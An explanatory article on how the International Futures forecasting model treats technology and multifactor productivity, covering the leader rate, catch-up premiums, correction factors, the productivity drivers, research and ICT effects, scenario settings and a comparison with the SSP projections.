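# How the International Futures model represents technology, productivity and knowledge

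## The model, its production function and the base rate of technological advance

International Futures (IFs) is a free, open-source computer model that forecasts economic, social and environmental change in 188 countries, year by year, to 2100. Barry Hughes built the first version and is the founding director of the Pardee Institute at the University of Denver (called the Pardee Center in older documents), which maintains the model today. IFs links separate models of population, education, health, the economy, infrastructure, governance, international politics, agriculture, energy and the environment, and passes results between them every year. For example, more schooling raises productivity, which raises GDP and brings in the tax revenue that pays for schools.

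Most of the work with IFs concerns human development and policy. O'Reilly's *Introducing International Futures*, the summary of a chapter from Hughes's 2019 book on the model, lists intergovernmental organisations, charities, national and local governments and multinational companies as partners of the project. A typical user wants to know what a policy would change, for example how much poverty would fall by 2050 if governments spent more on clean water. To find out, the user runs the model with and without the policy.

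Users usually compare an IFs scenario with the Base Case, also called the Current Path, which is the default forecast and assumes no major break in policy or technology. The Pardee Institute's *IFs Resources* page warns that IFs "does not predict a single future", and the Base Case is best used as a reference for comparing scenarios. It includes a chosen pace of technological progress, and that choice affects every comparison. In the economic model, the choice takes effect mainly through multifactor productivity.

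### Multifactor productivity

Multifactor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Economists measure its growth by subtraction, using growth accounting, a method Robert Solow set out in the 1950s.

Suppose a country's output grows by 3.2% in a year, while its stock of capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) grows by 4% and its labour force by 1%. Capital earns 40% of national income and labour 60%, and the method weights their growth by those shares. Capital then accounts for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, a total of 2.2 points. The remaining 1.0 point is growth in multifactor productivity.

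That last point is a remainder, so it includes everything the other terms miss. People often call it "technology", but the OECD notes that it also reflects economies of scale, changes in how fully firms use their capacity, and measurement error.

Separating the remainder from capital matters a good deal for long forecasts, as China shows. Hughes and Narayan (2021), in *Enhancing integrated analysis of national and global goal pursuit by endogenizing economic productivity*, calculated that the United States had 14.7 times China's capital stock in 1960 but only 0.76 times in 2015. Over the same period, the ratio of American to Chinese productivity fell only from 3.6 to 3.2. Treating China's income growth as technological catch-up would therefore badly overstate how close the country had come to the technological frontier.

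### The production function

IFs turns capital, labour and productivity into output with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation in growth economics. Hughes (2015), in *IFs Economic Model Documentation*, gives it in this form:

VADDP = CDA × TEFF × CAPUT × KS^α × LABS^(1−α)

The model solves the equation separately for each country and each economic sector. The symbols mean:

- VADDP: potential value added, the worth of what a sector produces minus the inputs it buys from other sectors.
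- CDA: a constant that IFs calculates in the first year, so that the equation reproduces the real data for that year.
- TEFF: the accumulated level of multifactor productivity.
- CAPUT: capacity utilisation, the share of productive capacity in use. It responds to unsold inventories. *Supplemental Information*, a technical supplement to a recent preprint that uses IFs, puts its long-run target at 0.8.
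- KS: the capital stock.
- LABS: labour.
- α: the weight on capital, between zero and one. The weight on labour is 1 − α, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

The model has six sectors: agriculture, energy, raw materials, manufactures, services, and information and communication technology (ICT). GDP is the sum of their value added. Actual value added can fall short of its potential, for instance when a country has a physical shortage of energy. The weight α changes gradually over the decades, because capital tends to count for somewhat less as a country gets richer.

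TEFF is a stock, like the capital stock. It starts at 1 in the first year, and each year IFs multiplies it by one plus that year's productivity growth:

TEFF this year = TEFF last year × (1 + productivity growth)

So small differences in the yearly rate compound. At 1% a year, TEFF reaches about 2.1 after 75 years, at 2% about 4.4, and at 3% about 9.2. These multiples understate the effect on GDP, because a richer economy also invests more and builds up capital faster. By default, IFs subtracts part of the economic damage from climate change from TEFF itself, so a hot decade also lowers TEFF in later years.

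IFs productivity figures are hard to compare with those of other models because IFs puts education, health, infrastructure and everything else into TEFF. Many growth models instead treat education as something that makes labour more effective and attach it to the labour term. The Pardee Center's *Economics*, the fullest current description of the economic model, explains that many of these influences, especially infrastructure, plainly affect both capital and labour. The reasoning is fair, but the choice means that "productivity" in IFs includes much that another modeller would count as human capital.

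### Agriculture and energy

Two of the six sectors do not normally use this equation. IFs has separate physical models for agriculture and energy, which count tonnes and barrels. By default the system converts their production into money and overwrites what the production function would have given. (Two switches, agon and enon, turn the override off.)

In the energy model, output depends on capital and the capital-output ratio (the capital needed per unit of energy), but not on labour. *IFs Energy Model Documentation* (Hughes, Solórzano and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology lowers this ratio by a preset percentage each year, which users can change for each fuel, while depletion raises it for oil, gas and coal. The size of the depletion effect is unclear. According to the text, costs double when half the resource is gone, but the equation for fossil fuels raises the resource ratio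 to the power 0.4, which increases costs by only about 32% at that point. For solar and wind, the ratio represents the cost of generating electricity. The model adds a surcharge of up to 50% for storage and grid balancing once the two together supply more than a set share of energy, which is half by default.

The Pardee Center's *Crop Production* describes a separate productivity term for crop yields. The term grows with an initial trend that halves over a century, pressure from low world crop stocks, and changes in agricultural productivity calculated in the economic model. Growth slows as yields approach a ceiling of at least 1.5 times the country's starting yield. Farming therefore benefits from some of the progress in the wider economy. The energy model's cost equation has no such link, so if a user doubles the general rate of technological advance, the world becomes much richer but solar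 power technology improves no faster.

### The leader rate

For the other four sectors, everything turns on how fast TEFF grows. Yearly productivity growth is a sum of four parts:

productivity growth = base terms + driver adjustments + correction factors + user adjustments

The base terms are a rate for the world's technological leader and a premium for countries that are catching up. The driver adjustments raise or lower a country's rate according to its human, social, physical and knowledge capital. The correction factors reconcile the formula with each country's record. The user adjustments are zero unless a user changes them in a scenario.

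The leader-rate parameter, mfpleadr, applies to every country. The default leader is the United States, and Hughes and Narayan give the default rate as about 1% a year, with some variation between sectors. They base this on American multifactor productivity, which grew by an average of 1.1% a year from 1960 to 2014. The leader's ICT sector has its own rate, which gradually converges on that of services.

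Productivity growth moved in long swings around that average. Using ten-year moving averages, Hughes and Narayan found that it declined in high-income countries from at least 1970 until the early 1980s, and in the other income groups until the early 1990s. They suspect that the end of post-war rebuilding, the oil shocks and the debt crises, and later globalisation and new technology, caused the swings. Health, infrastructure and years of schooling changed far too steadily to explain them.

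The leader rate is an assumption, which the Pardee Center's *The Production Function* calls "an unexplained residual" in a formula whose other parts IFs mostly computes. The benefit the paper names is that users can enter any values they choose, including ones that represent the fifty-year waves of innovation that some economists believe in. If American research spending rises in a scenario, the driver adjustments make the United States more productive, but the leader rate stays where the user set it, so the frontier that other countries follow advances no faster.

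### The catch-up premium

Other countries receive the leader rate plus or minus a premium that depends on their income. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, so countries behind the frontier can improve faster than those on it, provided they have reached some basic level of development. Very poor countries may lack the engineers, electricity or working courts to use what others have invented, and rich countries have little left to copy. The premium should therefore be highest at middle incomes, and a graph of it against income should look like an upside-down U.

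Economists have disagreed for decades about whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones. In his 1997 article "Divergence, Big Time", Lant Pritchett argued that the gap between them had widened enormously over more than a century. Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou were also sceptical about catch-up in 2020, but Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian argued in 2021 that there had been a strong shift towards convergence.

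The productivity data gathered for IFs suggest that much of the dispute comes from comparing different periods. Hughes and Narayan found that productivity grew faster in richer countries in 1960 and 1970, but faster in poorer ones since 2000. The productivity gap between the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the rest of the world widened slowly until about 2000, then shrank by roughly a third by 2014. That is a large change, but it covers a much shorter period than the divergence before it.

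The Pardee team's handling of the premium has changed along with the evidence. Older versions of IFs had the upside-down U written into the code. Hughes and Narayan put the default premium at about 1 percentage point for low-income countries and 2 to 3 points for lower-middle-income countries, with upper-middle-income countries starting to slow as they near the top. The current version, as the Pardee Center describes it, works the curve out afresh from recent data each time the team moves the model to a new base year:

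1. IFs takes each country's recent growth tendency and subtracts the growth that capital and labour account for. It then subtracts the leader rate.
2. It averages what is left within each of the World Bank's four income groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high). That average is the group's premium.
3. It pairs each premium with the group's average GDP per capita, adjusted for differences in local prices.
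4. The result is four points on a graph. IFs interpolates between them to find the premium for any income level.

Countries richer than the leader get an increasingly negative premium. This is mainly meant to handle oil exporters, whose incomes are high relative to their level of technology.

The four points formed an upside-down U with base years of 2015 and 2017, but the Pardee Center expects that the pattern may change with the next base year. Letting the data set the curve is surely better than hard-coding it. But it means that a forecast to 2100 extends a pattern from about two decades of growth, the period most favourable to catch-up in the modern record. If the team had fitted the same curve to data from the 1960s, the model would have shown poor countries falling further behind for the rest of the forecast.

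### Correction factors

Four points on a graph cannot match the record of 188 countries, because some have grown much faster or more slowly than others at their income level. IFs uses correction factors to account for these differences. Calculating them first requires a reasonable estimate of how fast each country tends to grow.

That figure comes from 20 years of GDP data, including near-term estimates from the International Monetary Fund. IFs averages growth over the first 15 years and over the last five, then takes the midpoint of the two averages, so each recent year counts three times as much as each earlier one. The team leaves out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. IFs also keeps each country's tendency from falling below its population growth, on the reasoning that even a collapse as long as Venezuela's will eventually end.

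IFs subtracts the estimated contributions of capital and labour from this tendency, sector by sector. The remainder is the productivity growth that the formula should produce in the first year. The country's correction is the difference between this remainder and the growth that the base terms and driver adjustments actually produce. A further global correction keeps world growth in the early forecast years close to its recent pace.

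These subtractions partly rely on limited data. IFs estimates capital growth from each country's investment rate, and during tuning the team found the estimates too high and halved them. The Pardee Center calls this step arbitrary and attributes it to the lack of good data on capital by sector. In a country where capital has a weight of 0.4 and its growth was first estimated at 6%, halving the estimate moves 1.2 percentage points of yearly growth from capital to productivity, which is more than the entire leader rate.

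After the first year, the country corrections shrink gradually to zero over a period that the user can set. The Pardee Center phases them out because it presumes that the full formula is fundamentally sound and regards any 20-year stretch as having peculiarities that will not last.

The clearest case is China, whose growth has far exceeded what the leader rate and the premium would give a country at its income. It therefore starts with a positive correction, and its growth slows as the correction fades. The code also caps growth in every Chinese sector at 8.5% when it sets the starting point, because the earlier surge is over. The formerly communist countries of Central Europe grew more slowly than the formula would give after the transition, so they start with a negative correction, and their growth speeds up as it fades.

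Fading is a sensible default when a spurt came from luck or a one-off reform. It works less well when a country has a lasting advantage that the driver adjustments fail to capture, because the forecast will gradually remove that advantage. In many forecasts for poorer countries, growth accelerates through the first half of the century as workers leave farms for more productive jobs, even though the team adjusted the starting rates to allow for this shift. The Pardee Center leaves open whether the acceleration is an insight or a weakness of the model.

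### A base rate worked through

The country below and its numbers are invented, except for the leader rate of 1% and a premium within the range that Hughes and Narayan report. It is a lower-middle-income country that has been growing fast. Its schooling, governance, infrastructure and research are all exactly typical for its income, so the driver adjustments are zero, and the user has made no changes.

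Growth averaged 7% over the earliest 15 years of data and 6% over the latest five. The midpoint gives a growth tendency of 6.5%. Capital has grown by 4% a year and has a weight of 0.4, so it accounts for 1.6 points. Labour has grown by 1% a year and has a weight of 0.6, so it accounts for 0.6 points. That leaves 4.3 points for productivity growth.

The formula gives less. The leader rate is 1.0% and the premium at this income is 2.3 points, for a total of 3.3%. The correction is the missing 1.0 point. Suppose it fades in a straight line over 40 years, while the country grows richer and its premium shrinks:

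| Percentage points a year | First year | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Catch-up premium | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Correction factor | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Productivity growth | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Productivity growth falls by 2.5 percentage points over 40 years, even without bad policy or adverse shocks. The shrinking premium accounts for 1.5 points of the fall and the fading correction for the other 1.0. If the correction had stayed at its first-year value and nothing else had changed, the country's productivity level after 40 years would be about a fifth higher.

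## How human, social, physical and knowledge capital change productivity growth

Two countries with the same income get the same leader rate and catch-up premium, even if only one has good schools and honest officials. The driver adjustments account for such differences. IFs sorts the drivers into four groups: human capital (schooling and health), social capital (the quality of government, freedom and conflict), physical capital (infrastructure and energy prices) and knowledge capital (research spending, trade openness and science and engineering degrees).

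### The driver gap

Most drivers follow one rule:

contribution to productivity growth = (actual value − expected value) × parameter

The expected value is the level typical for a country's GDP per capita. The driver gap is the actual value minus the expected value, and the parameter converts this gap into percentage points of yearly productivity growth. For adult schooling the parameter is 0.2, so if a country's adults have two more years of schooling than is typical for its income, productivity grows 0.4 points a year faster. A two-year shortfall slows growth by the same amount.

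Hughes (2005), in *Forecasting Productivity and Growth with International Futures (IFs)*, fitted this curve to data for 2000:

expected years of schooling = 2.13 × ln(GDP per capita in thousands of dollars) + 2.55

Cuba had a GDP per capita of $1,900, for which the curve gives 3.9 years of schooling, but Cuban adults averaged 7.8. Portugal had about $17,000, for which the curve gives 8.6 years, but Portuguese adults averaged 4.9. Each year above or below the curve changes productivity growth by 0.2 points, so Cuba gains about 0.8 points and Portugal loses about 0.7.

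IFs adjusts productivity growth only for the gap between a country's level on each driver and the level expected at its income. Schooling, health, roads and governance all tend to improve as countries get richer, and the catch-up premium already covers that improvement because it depends on income. Hughes considered two other reference points. Comparing every country with the world average would penalise sub-Saharan Africa on nearly every driver, enough to make most of its economies shrink. Comparing each country with its own starting point, as an earlier version of IFs did, risks a runaway loop in which schooling raises income, income pays for more schooling, and growth keeps accelerating.

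Under the current rule, a country's schooling advantage shrinks as its income rises, unless its schooling rises too. On the 2000 curve, each doubling of income raises expected schooling by about 1.5 years. Suppose a country's schooling is 1.5 years above the expected level, and its income doubles while its schooling stays the same. Its schooling now only matches the expected level, so it loses the growth bonus. The country keeps the extra productivity it has already gained, but it no longer grows faster than its peers.

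Higher income also raises the expected values of the other drivers. If a government spends heavily on schools but neglects corruption, the growth from schooling will gradually make the country's corruption look worse compared with the level expected at its income. Hughes and Narayan consider this a useful check on the model, since development usually involves many things improving together.

A few drivers have other reference points. IFs compares disability with the world average, and conflict and energy prices with their values in the first year. For vocational education, it uses recent changes in enrolment.

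### The parameters

The table gives the parameters that Hughes and Narayan published. Where they list none, it gives the comparable 2005 value from Hughes, if one exists. A typical gap here means one standard deviation of the gaps across countries.

| Group | Driver and unit | Parameter | Effect of a typical favourable gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Adult schooling, years | 0.20 | 0.56 |
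| Human | Education quality, test score | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Human | Child stunting, % | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Human | Education spending; life expectancy | 0 | 0 |
| Human | Disability; vocational education | not listed | – |
| Social | Government effectiveness, 6-point scale | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Social | Low corruption, 11-point scale | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Social | Economic freedom, 1 to 10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Social | Democracy | 0 | 0 |
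| Social | Political freedom | 0 (2005) | 0 |
| Social | Conflict | not listed | – |
| Physical | Roads, power, water and sanitation, index from −2 to 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Physical | Other infrastructure spending, % of GDP | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Physical | Energy prices | −0.10 (2005) | – |
| Physical | ICT infrastructure | not listed | – |
| Knowledge | Research and development spending, % of GDP | 1.50 | 0.18 |
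| Knowledge | Science and engineering degrees, % | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge | Trade openness, per 10 points of GDP | 0.20 (2005) | – |

A country one standard deviation better than expected on all ten drivers with a positive figure in the last column would gain about 3.8 points a year, nearly four times the leader rate. Research spending and science degrees account for only 0.4 points of that. Knowledge capital is the group closest to what most people mean by technology, but schooling and school quality together add three times as much.

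### Research spending

Although research spending has the largest parameter in the table, it has one of the smallest effects because the published differences in spending between countries are small. Hughes and Narayan put a typical gap at 0.12% of GDP. Multiplying that by the parameter of 1.5 gives 0.18 points of productivity growth a year. At that rate, productivity takes about 56 years (10 ÷ 0.18) to rise by 10%.

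The gap must also last that long. In the 2005 version, expected research spending rises by about 0.08% of GDP for every extra $1,000 of income per person. A country spending 0.12% of GDP more than expected therefore loses its lead once income per person rises by about $1,500, unless it keeps raising the share of GDP it spends on research.

Rich countries escape this erosion because Hughes capped expected research spending at roughly 3% of GDP, which the curve reaches at an income of about $40,000. If the current version keeps that ceiling, a rich country that spends 4% of GDP on research stays one point above the expected level for as long as it maintains that spending. At the current parameter, that gap adds 1.5 points to annual productivity growth before any damping, which is more than the leader rate.

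The spread of 0.12 also looks small for a variable whose expected value runs from near zero to 3% of GDP. If the true spread is larger, research has a greater effect on productivity growth in the model than the table shows.

The studies that Hughes reviewed in 2005 estimated that spending an extra 1% of GDP on research adds between 0.78 and 2 percentage points to yearly growth. Hughes thought the upper figure sounded like a "free lunch", since money achieves little without scientists and laboratories, and arbitrarily divided it by four. The model's parameter stayed at the resulting 0.5 until the 2021 study tripled it.

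The new statistical evidence for tripling it was thin. Hughes and Narayan had research data for one year, 2015, covering 111 countries, and the research gap explained about 4% of the variation in productivity. Their regression table gives an estimate of 2.70 for the effect, but their parameter table gives 1.72, labeled as an average across years, although the regression table shows only one year. The chosen value of 1.5 does fall within the range Hughes found in the literature.

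Another weakness is how quickly research spending takes effect. The equation in Hughes's 2015 documentation uses the previous year's spending, so a bigger research budget raises productivity growth the next year. In 2005 Hughes had suggested adding a delay, perhaps by smoothing the spending figures. The 2005 review also cites Yasser Abdih and Frederick Joutz, who found that new knowledge spreads slowly through the American economy and that doubling the stock of patents raises productivity by only about 10% in the long run.

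### Trade and science degrees

Trade openness means exports plus imports as a percentage of GDP. It is in the knowledge group because trade carries technology between countries. Openness has almost no relationship with income, so IFs has no sensible expected value for it and compares each country with its own starting point:

contribution = (smoothed openness − starting openness) ÷ 10 × sensitivity

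The smoothed figure is 80% the previous year's average and 20% the latest data. In Hughes's equations, the sensitivity is a base parameter multiplied by (2 − starting openness ÷ 50), kept between 0.1 and 2 times the base. A country with starting openness of 25% of GDP gets 1.5 times the base effect. One that starts at 100% gets the minimum of 0.1 times, so the same increase in trade has fifteen times as much effect in the first country as in the second.

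Because the starting point stays fixed, a lasting rise in openness raises growth permanently. With the 2005 parameter, a country that starts at 50%, raises its openness by 10 percentage points and stays there grows about 0.2 percentage points a year faster for the rest of the century. However, the parameter was based on an OECD estimate, cited by Hughes, that such a rise increases GDP per capita by 4% in total. In the model, the gain passes 4% after about 20 years and reaches 16% after 75.

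The parameter for science and engineering degrees has the opposite sign from the estimates. Hughes and Narayan found that countries with more such degrees than expected had slightly lower productivity, both in 2000 (49 countries) and in 2015 (111 countries), though neither result was statistically significant. The average estimate was −0.04, and the team set the parameter at +0.01. Because the gaps between countries are large, even this small parameter means that a typical gap adds 0.22 points a year, more than a typical gap in research spending does.

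The positive effect of scientists and engineers on productivity in this forecast comes entirely from prior belief. That belief is reasonable, and a weak negative correlation does not prove that they lower productivity.

### Information and communication technology

ICT enters the model in two places, the first of which is the physical capital group, where it counts as infrastructure. ICT has spread so fast that the typical level of access at a given income keeps changing, so the Pardee Center sees no stable basis for an expected value. IFs instead smooths the yearly changes in an index of ICT infrastructure and multiplies them by a parameter, so a country gains productivity while it is getting connected.

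Once access is nearly universal, the index stops rising and ICT infrastructure's contribution to productivity growth fades to zero. The country keeps its higher level of productivity.

An older version of IFs worked in almost the opposite way. The Pardee Center's *Multifactor Productivity (MFP)* describes a bonus to productivity growth that increased with the number of people online, up to a fixed maximum. A fully connected world therefore got the largest boost, whereas in the current version it gets none. The current structure fits the view that computers bring a one-time gain in the efficiency of existing work. It leaves out later gains from new uses that people invent for a network everyone already has.

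The model also represents ICT on the production side, as one of its six economic sectors. Hughes's team separated it from the others in 2002, after a long argument among economists about the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh had found that yearly productivity growth rose from 0.34% in 1973–95 to 0.99% in 1995–98. Economists agreed that firms had become far better at making computers, but disagreed about how much other industries gained by using them.

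Because ICT is a separate sector, the model can give ICT producers very fast productivity growth without assuming the same for banks and shops. Hughes expected the sector's contribution to weaken as demand became saturated and the industry matured, so the leader's ICT productivity growth rate drifts towards that of services. In the Base Case, both of the special boosts from ICT have largely faded by late in the century.

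### The statistical evidence

To test the drivers, Hughes and Narayan first calculated how far each one, such as schooling or governance, was above or below the level expected for a country's income. They then checked whether countries with better values than expected also had higher productivity, making the comparison separately for individual years between 1990 and 2015.

Most of the relationships had the expected sign, but they were weak. Across 111 countries in 2015, schooling gaps explained 4% of the variation in productivity, government effectiveness 7% and corruption 9%. Some earlier results were stronger but came from fewer countries. In 2010, for instance, education quality explained 24% of the variation across 31 countries.

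The published p-values, which normally show how easily chance could produce a result, are little help because they probably describe the whole regression, including the effect of income. Stunting has a p-value of 0.00 even though its t-value of −0.24 is far from significant.

A harder problem is that these regressions compare countries at one moment, while the model forecasts change over time. When Hughes and Narayan followed countries through time, they found very poor relationships, often with the wrong sign. They attribute this to long swings in productivity, which the slow-moving drivers cannot explain. They may well be right, but the model still lacks direct evidence that improving a driver speeds up a country's productivity growth as the rule assumes.

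The regressions also explain the level of productivity and don't show how fast a gap changes it, so the team had to choose that speed. In IFs, a typical schooling gap has its full estimated effect after about 19 years, and a typical gap in government effectiveness after about 28. The growth bonus doesn't stop at that point, so if the gap persists, productivity keeps rising past the level that the regression supports.

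Hughes and Narayan also checked the formula as a whole. They compared GDP growth from 2010 to 2020 in the ten countries with the highest productivity growth in the 2015 calculations and the ten with the lowest. The first group, which included Cambodia, China and Ireland, grew much faster than the second, which included France, Haiti and Japan. This supports the formula less than it seems to, because the calculations used each country's measured productivity growth in 2015 and so partly selected countries that were already growing fast.

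### Overlap, judgement and damping

Countries that do better than expected for their income on one measure tend to do better on others too. For example, those with unusually effective governments for their income usually also have unusually little corruption. Hughes and Narayan found that differences from the expected level on one of these two measures explain 74% of the variation in differences on the other. If the model adds the full productivity effect of both, it may count the same advantage twice.

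The team kept both drivers because a government can improve one without the other, and users want to test such policies separately. The list of drivers is long for the same reason. A model with two or three would be easier to estimate, but users could not see how clean water or better courts affect growth. Standard statistical methods handle so many overlapping variables poorly, and studies rarely report how long effects take, so the team relied heavily on judgement.

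Some parameters reflect judgement rather than the statistical results. Democracy had the strongest result of any driver in 2015, with a t-value of 3.63, but its parameter is zero because other studies disagree about whether democracy helps growth. Life expectancy and education spending also have parameters of zero, because they overlap with the other measures of human capital. Users can switch all three drivers back on.

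Hughes and Narayan used principal components analysis, which finds sets of variables that move together. It clearly identified human and social capital as groups, but gave much weaker support to physical and knowledge capital. The knowledge group is doubtful because research gaps explain only 1% of the variation in trade gaps, but about 30% of the variation in education quality and in government effectiveness. Research spending seems to be more closely associated with good government and education than with trade.

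The grouping affects forecasts because IFs applies its final limit to the group totals. A function called MFPContribAdj shrinks unusually large positive or negative contributions, on the reasoning that a huge advance in one area does less good when other areas lag behind. The Pardee Center itself calls this reduction arbitrary. It moderates extreme scenarios, so a user who doubles a very large driver gap should not expect twice the effect.

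### Research and the frontier

In the growth theory that Paul Romer developed from the 1980s, knowledge is special because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A discovery in one firm therefore makes others more productive, and having more researchers speeds up technological progress across the whole economy. According to the summary of this tradition in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), long-run growth depends on the resources devoted to innovation and on institutions that prevent underinvestment in it.

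In IFs, research raises productivity, but the model leaves out most of the mechanism. It adjusts productivity growth according to the gap between a country's research spending, as a share of GDP, and the share typical at its income level. Luxembourg and the United States would get the same boost from the same gap, although the American research would produce far more new knowledge. If China's research spending grows exactly as expected for its rising income, it adds nothing to Chinese productivity growth, however many scientists the country employs.

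In the equations, one country's research also does not directly affect another's productivity. In the documentation by Hughes, the research term uses only a country's own spending, its own expected value and the parameter. The user sets the leader rate, so it does not respond to research either.

A country can benefit from foreign technology indirectly, through trade. Greater trade openness raises productivity growth, and imports of manufactured goods, which partly stand in for imported technology, help determine how much of its potential output a country actually produces. Both effects depend on how much a country trades, regardless of how much research its partners do.

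This omission matters because the literature that Hughes reviewed in 2005 included evidence of spillovers. Dominique Guellec and Bruno van Pottelsberghe, for example, had found that foreign research significantly raised productivity in OECD countries between 1980 and 1998. Hughes acknowledged that IFs differs from Romer's tradition, describing the model as eclectic and as giving governance more weight than that tradition usually does. To represent a worldwide surge in research that moves the frontier, a user has to estimate the effect outside the model and raise the leader rate by hand.

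## How technology assumptions shape long-range growth forecasts

The leader rate is one of four settings that let a user change productivity growth directly. The Pardee Center lists three others, all of them zero by default:

| Setting | What it changes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| mfpleadr | The leader rate, which every country receives | About 1% a year |
| mfpbasgr | Productivity growth everywhere, by a constant amount | 0 |
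| mfpbasinc | Productivity growth everywhere, by an amount that builds up each year | 0 |
| mfpadd | Productivity growth in the countries or regions the user picks | 0 |

Users can change the rate of catch-up too, according to IAMC's *Policy*, a page in a catalogue of models that combine economics and climate.

The mfpbasinc setting suits a user who expects progress to speed up or slow down gradually. Suppose productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, and the user adds 0.01 percentage points in the first year, 0.02 in the second and so on. After 25 years, productivity is only 3% higher than it would have been, so a forecast that stops in 2050 would hardly show the acceleration. After 75 years, it is about a third higher.

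If a user raises the leader rate from the first year, smaller correction factors may cancel the change at first, and the extra growth will appear only as those factors fade. Recent versions of IFs take their first three years of growth from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), so scenarios usually start after those years.

Adding growth through mfpadd is an example of what Turner, Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Scenario Analysis in International Futures (IFs)*, call the "brute force" method. The user changes a result directly instead of changing its causes. This is easy and keeps the model stable, but the guide warns that changing a cause is often more realistic. With mfpadd, a user can add half a percentage point to Kenya's productivity growth without any extra spending or delay. To get the same growth from schooling, the Kenyan government has to pay for teachers and wait for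 the pupils to reach working age.

### What an extra percentage point does

An extra point of productivity growth raises output by more than it raises productivity, because of the investment that follows.

The following sum is an illustration, not an IFs run. Take an economy with a constant labour force and a capital weight of 0.4, and assume that its capital stock grows as fast as its output. Then:

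output growth = productivity growth + 0.4 × output growth

so output growth is roughly productivity growth divided by 0.6. Over 75 years, that gives:

| Multiple of the starting level | Productivity grows 1% a year | Productivity grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Output if capital stays fixed | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Output if capital keeps pace | 3.5 | 11.9 |

The extra percentage point more than triples final output when investment is included, but only doubles it otherwise. Lowering the capital weight from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the 11.9 figure to 8.3.

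An actual IFs run would probably show a smaller difference. The capital weight falls as countries get richer, and faster growth means poorer countries sooner reach the incomes at which the catch-up premium shrinks. Higher incomes also raise the expected values of the drivers. On the 2000 curve for schooling, each doubling of income lowers a country's yearly growth by 0.3 points if its schools do not improve. Even so, a one-point change in the leader rate has a larger effect than most policies a user could test.

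### Comparison with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

The Base Case is close to another widely used set of projections, which Rob Dellink and colleagues at the OECD produced for the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Climate researchers use these scenarios to describe how population, education, cities and economies might develop over the century. Hughes and Narayan compared the OECD productivity figures with those in a pre-pandemic version of the Base Case, focusing mainly on SSP2, the "Middle of the Road" pathway, whose story is the most similar to the Base Case.

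Both series are set to 1 in 2015 and combined as a simple average across countries, so Malta counts as much as China. On this measure, the Base Case runs parallel to and slightly below SSP2. It is about as close to SSP4, the "Inequality" pathway, which has almost the same global average.

The projections differ more on how quickly poor countries catch up. In IFs, countries outside the OECD catch up slowly at first, partly because the model used IMF data and estimates up to 2021. They catch up faster from then until mid-century, as Africa, Latin America and developing Asia narrow the gaps in health, education and governance. After that, their progress slows. By 2100 the ratio of OECD to non-OECD productivity has fallen by about a third in IFs, and by roughly another 10% in SSP2.

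Hughes and Narayan consider the IFs figure conservative, because the ratio fell by as much between 2000 and 2014 alone. But those were unusually good years for poorer countries.

The agreement on global productivity is weak evidence that either projection is right. Both models use a Cobb-Douglas production function and assume that countries converge towards a moving frontier at a speed that depends on each country's circumstances. Hughes and Narayan note that the IFs base rates are not very different from those behind the SSPs. If the frontier advances by 2% a year, both projections will be too low.

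The comparison shows that IFs remains reasonably stable despite its added complexity. The model has 16 productivity drivers, most of which both respond to economic growth and affect it. These feedback loops could easily have produced runaway growth or collapse.

The two series also define productivity differently. The OECD team counts the benefits of education as better labour, while IFs counts them as productivity. Setting both series to 1 in 2015 removes the difference in starting levels, but not in growth. IFs productivity still runs slightly below SSP2 despite this additional source of growth, so growth from the other sources must be further below SSP2 in the Base Case than the graph suggests.

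### Checks against actual growth

The best check on a forecast is what happened afterwards. The closest that Hughes and Narayan come is their comparison of the ten countries with the highest calculated productivity growth in 2015 and the ten with the lowest:

- **Highest:** Azerbaijan, Cambodia, China, Georgia, Ireland, Lithuania, the Maldives, Mongolia, Myanmar and Turkmenistan.
- **Lowest:** five African countries (Algeria, Lesotho, Mauritius, Zambia and the Republic of the Congo), plus France, Japan, Iran, Haiti and Suriname.

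The top group's faster GDP growth between 2010 and 2020 is weak evidence for the formula, because the calculation was made halfway through that decade and used measured productivity growth. Ireland's GDP, for example, jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. That jump probably helped put Ireland in the top group and was then counted in that group's growth.

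The figures for 2019 and 2020 are also IMF estimates from before the pandemic. Leaving out the pandemic is fair, since no productivity formula could have predicted it, but this leaves the comparison with only three years of actual data after 2015. The comparison uses GDP growth, which depends on investment and the size of the labour force as well as productivity.

The check also doesn't compare the forecast with any other. A simple rule that fast-growing countries will keep growing fast might have produced much the same list of twenty countries. Ranking the other 166 countries in the model would be harder and more useful.

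A cleaner test would run the 2015 version of IFs on the data available then and compare its forecasts for the following decade with actual growth and with a simple extrapolation. Hughes and Narayan do not report such a test. According to the technical page of ISS African Futures, a programme that uses IFs at the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) in Pretoria, IFs projections have proved comparable to data published later. The page gives no error figures. The claim also appears in a passage about filling gaps in African statistics, and estimating a missing number for a recent year is much easier than forecasting growth to 2050.

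### Leapfrogging in Africa

ISS has published some of the most detailed technology scenarios made with IFs. In its *Combined scenario*, the ISS African Futures programme expects most of Africa's future growth to come from multifactor productivity. One way to raise it is leapfrogging, or skipping a stage of technology, as millions of Africans did when they bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline. The leader rate stays the same in this scenario, but African countries adopt existing technology faster.

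The latest version is in ISS African Futures' *Large Infrastructure*, updated in May 2026. The changes start in 2027, build up over ten years and then stay in place until 2050. ISS based the size of the changes on what countries in South Asia and South America had achieved at similar stages of development.

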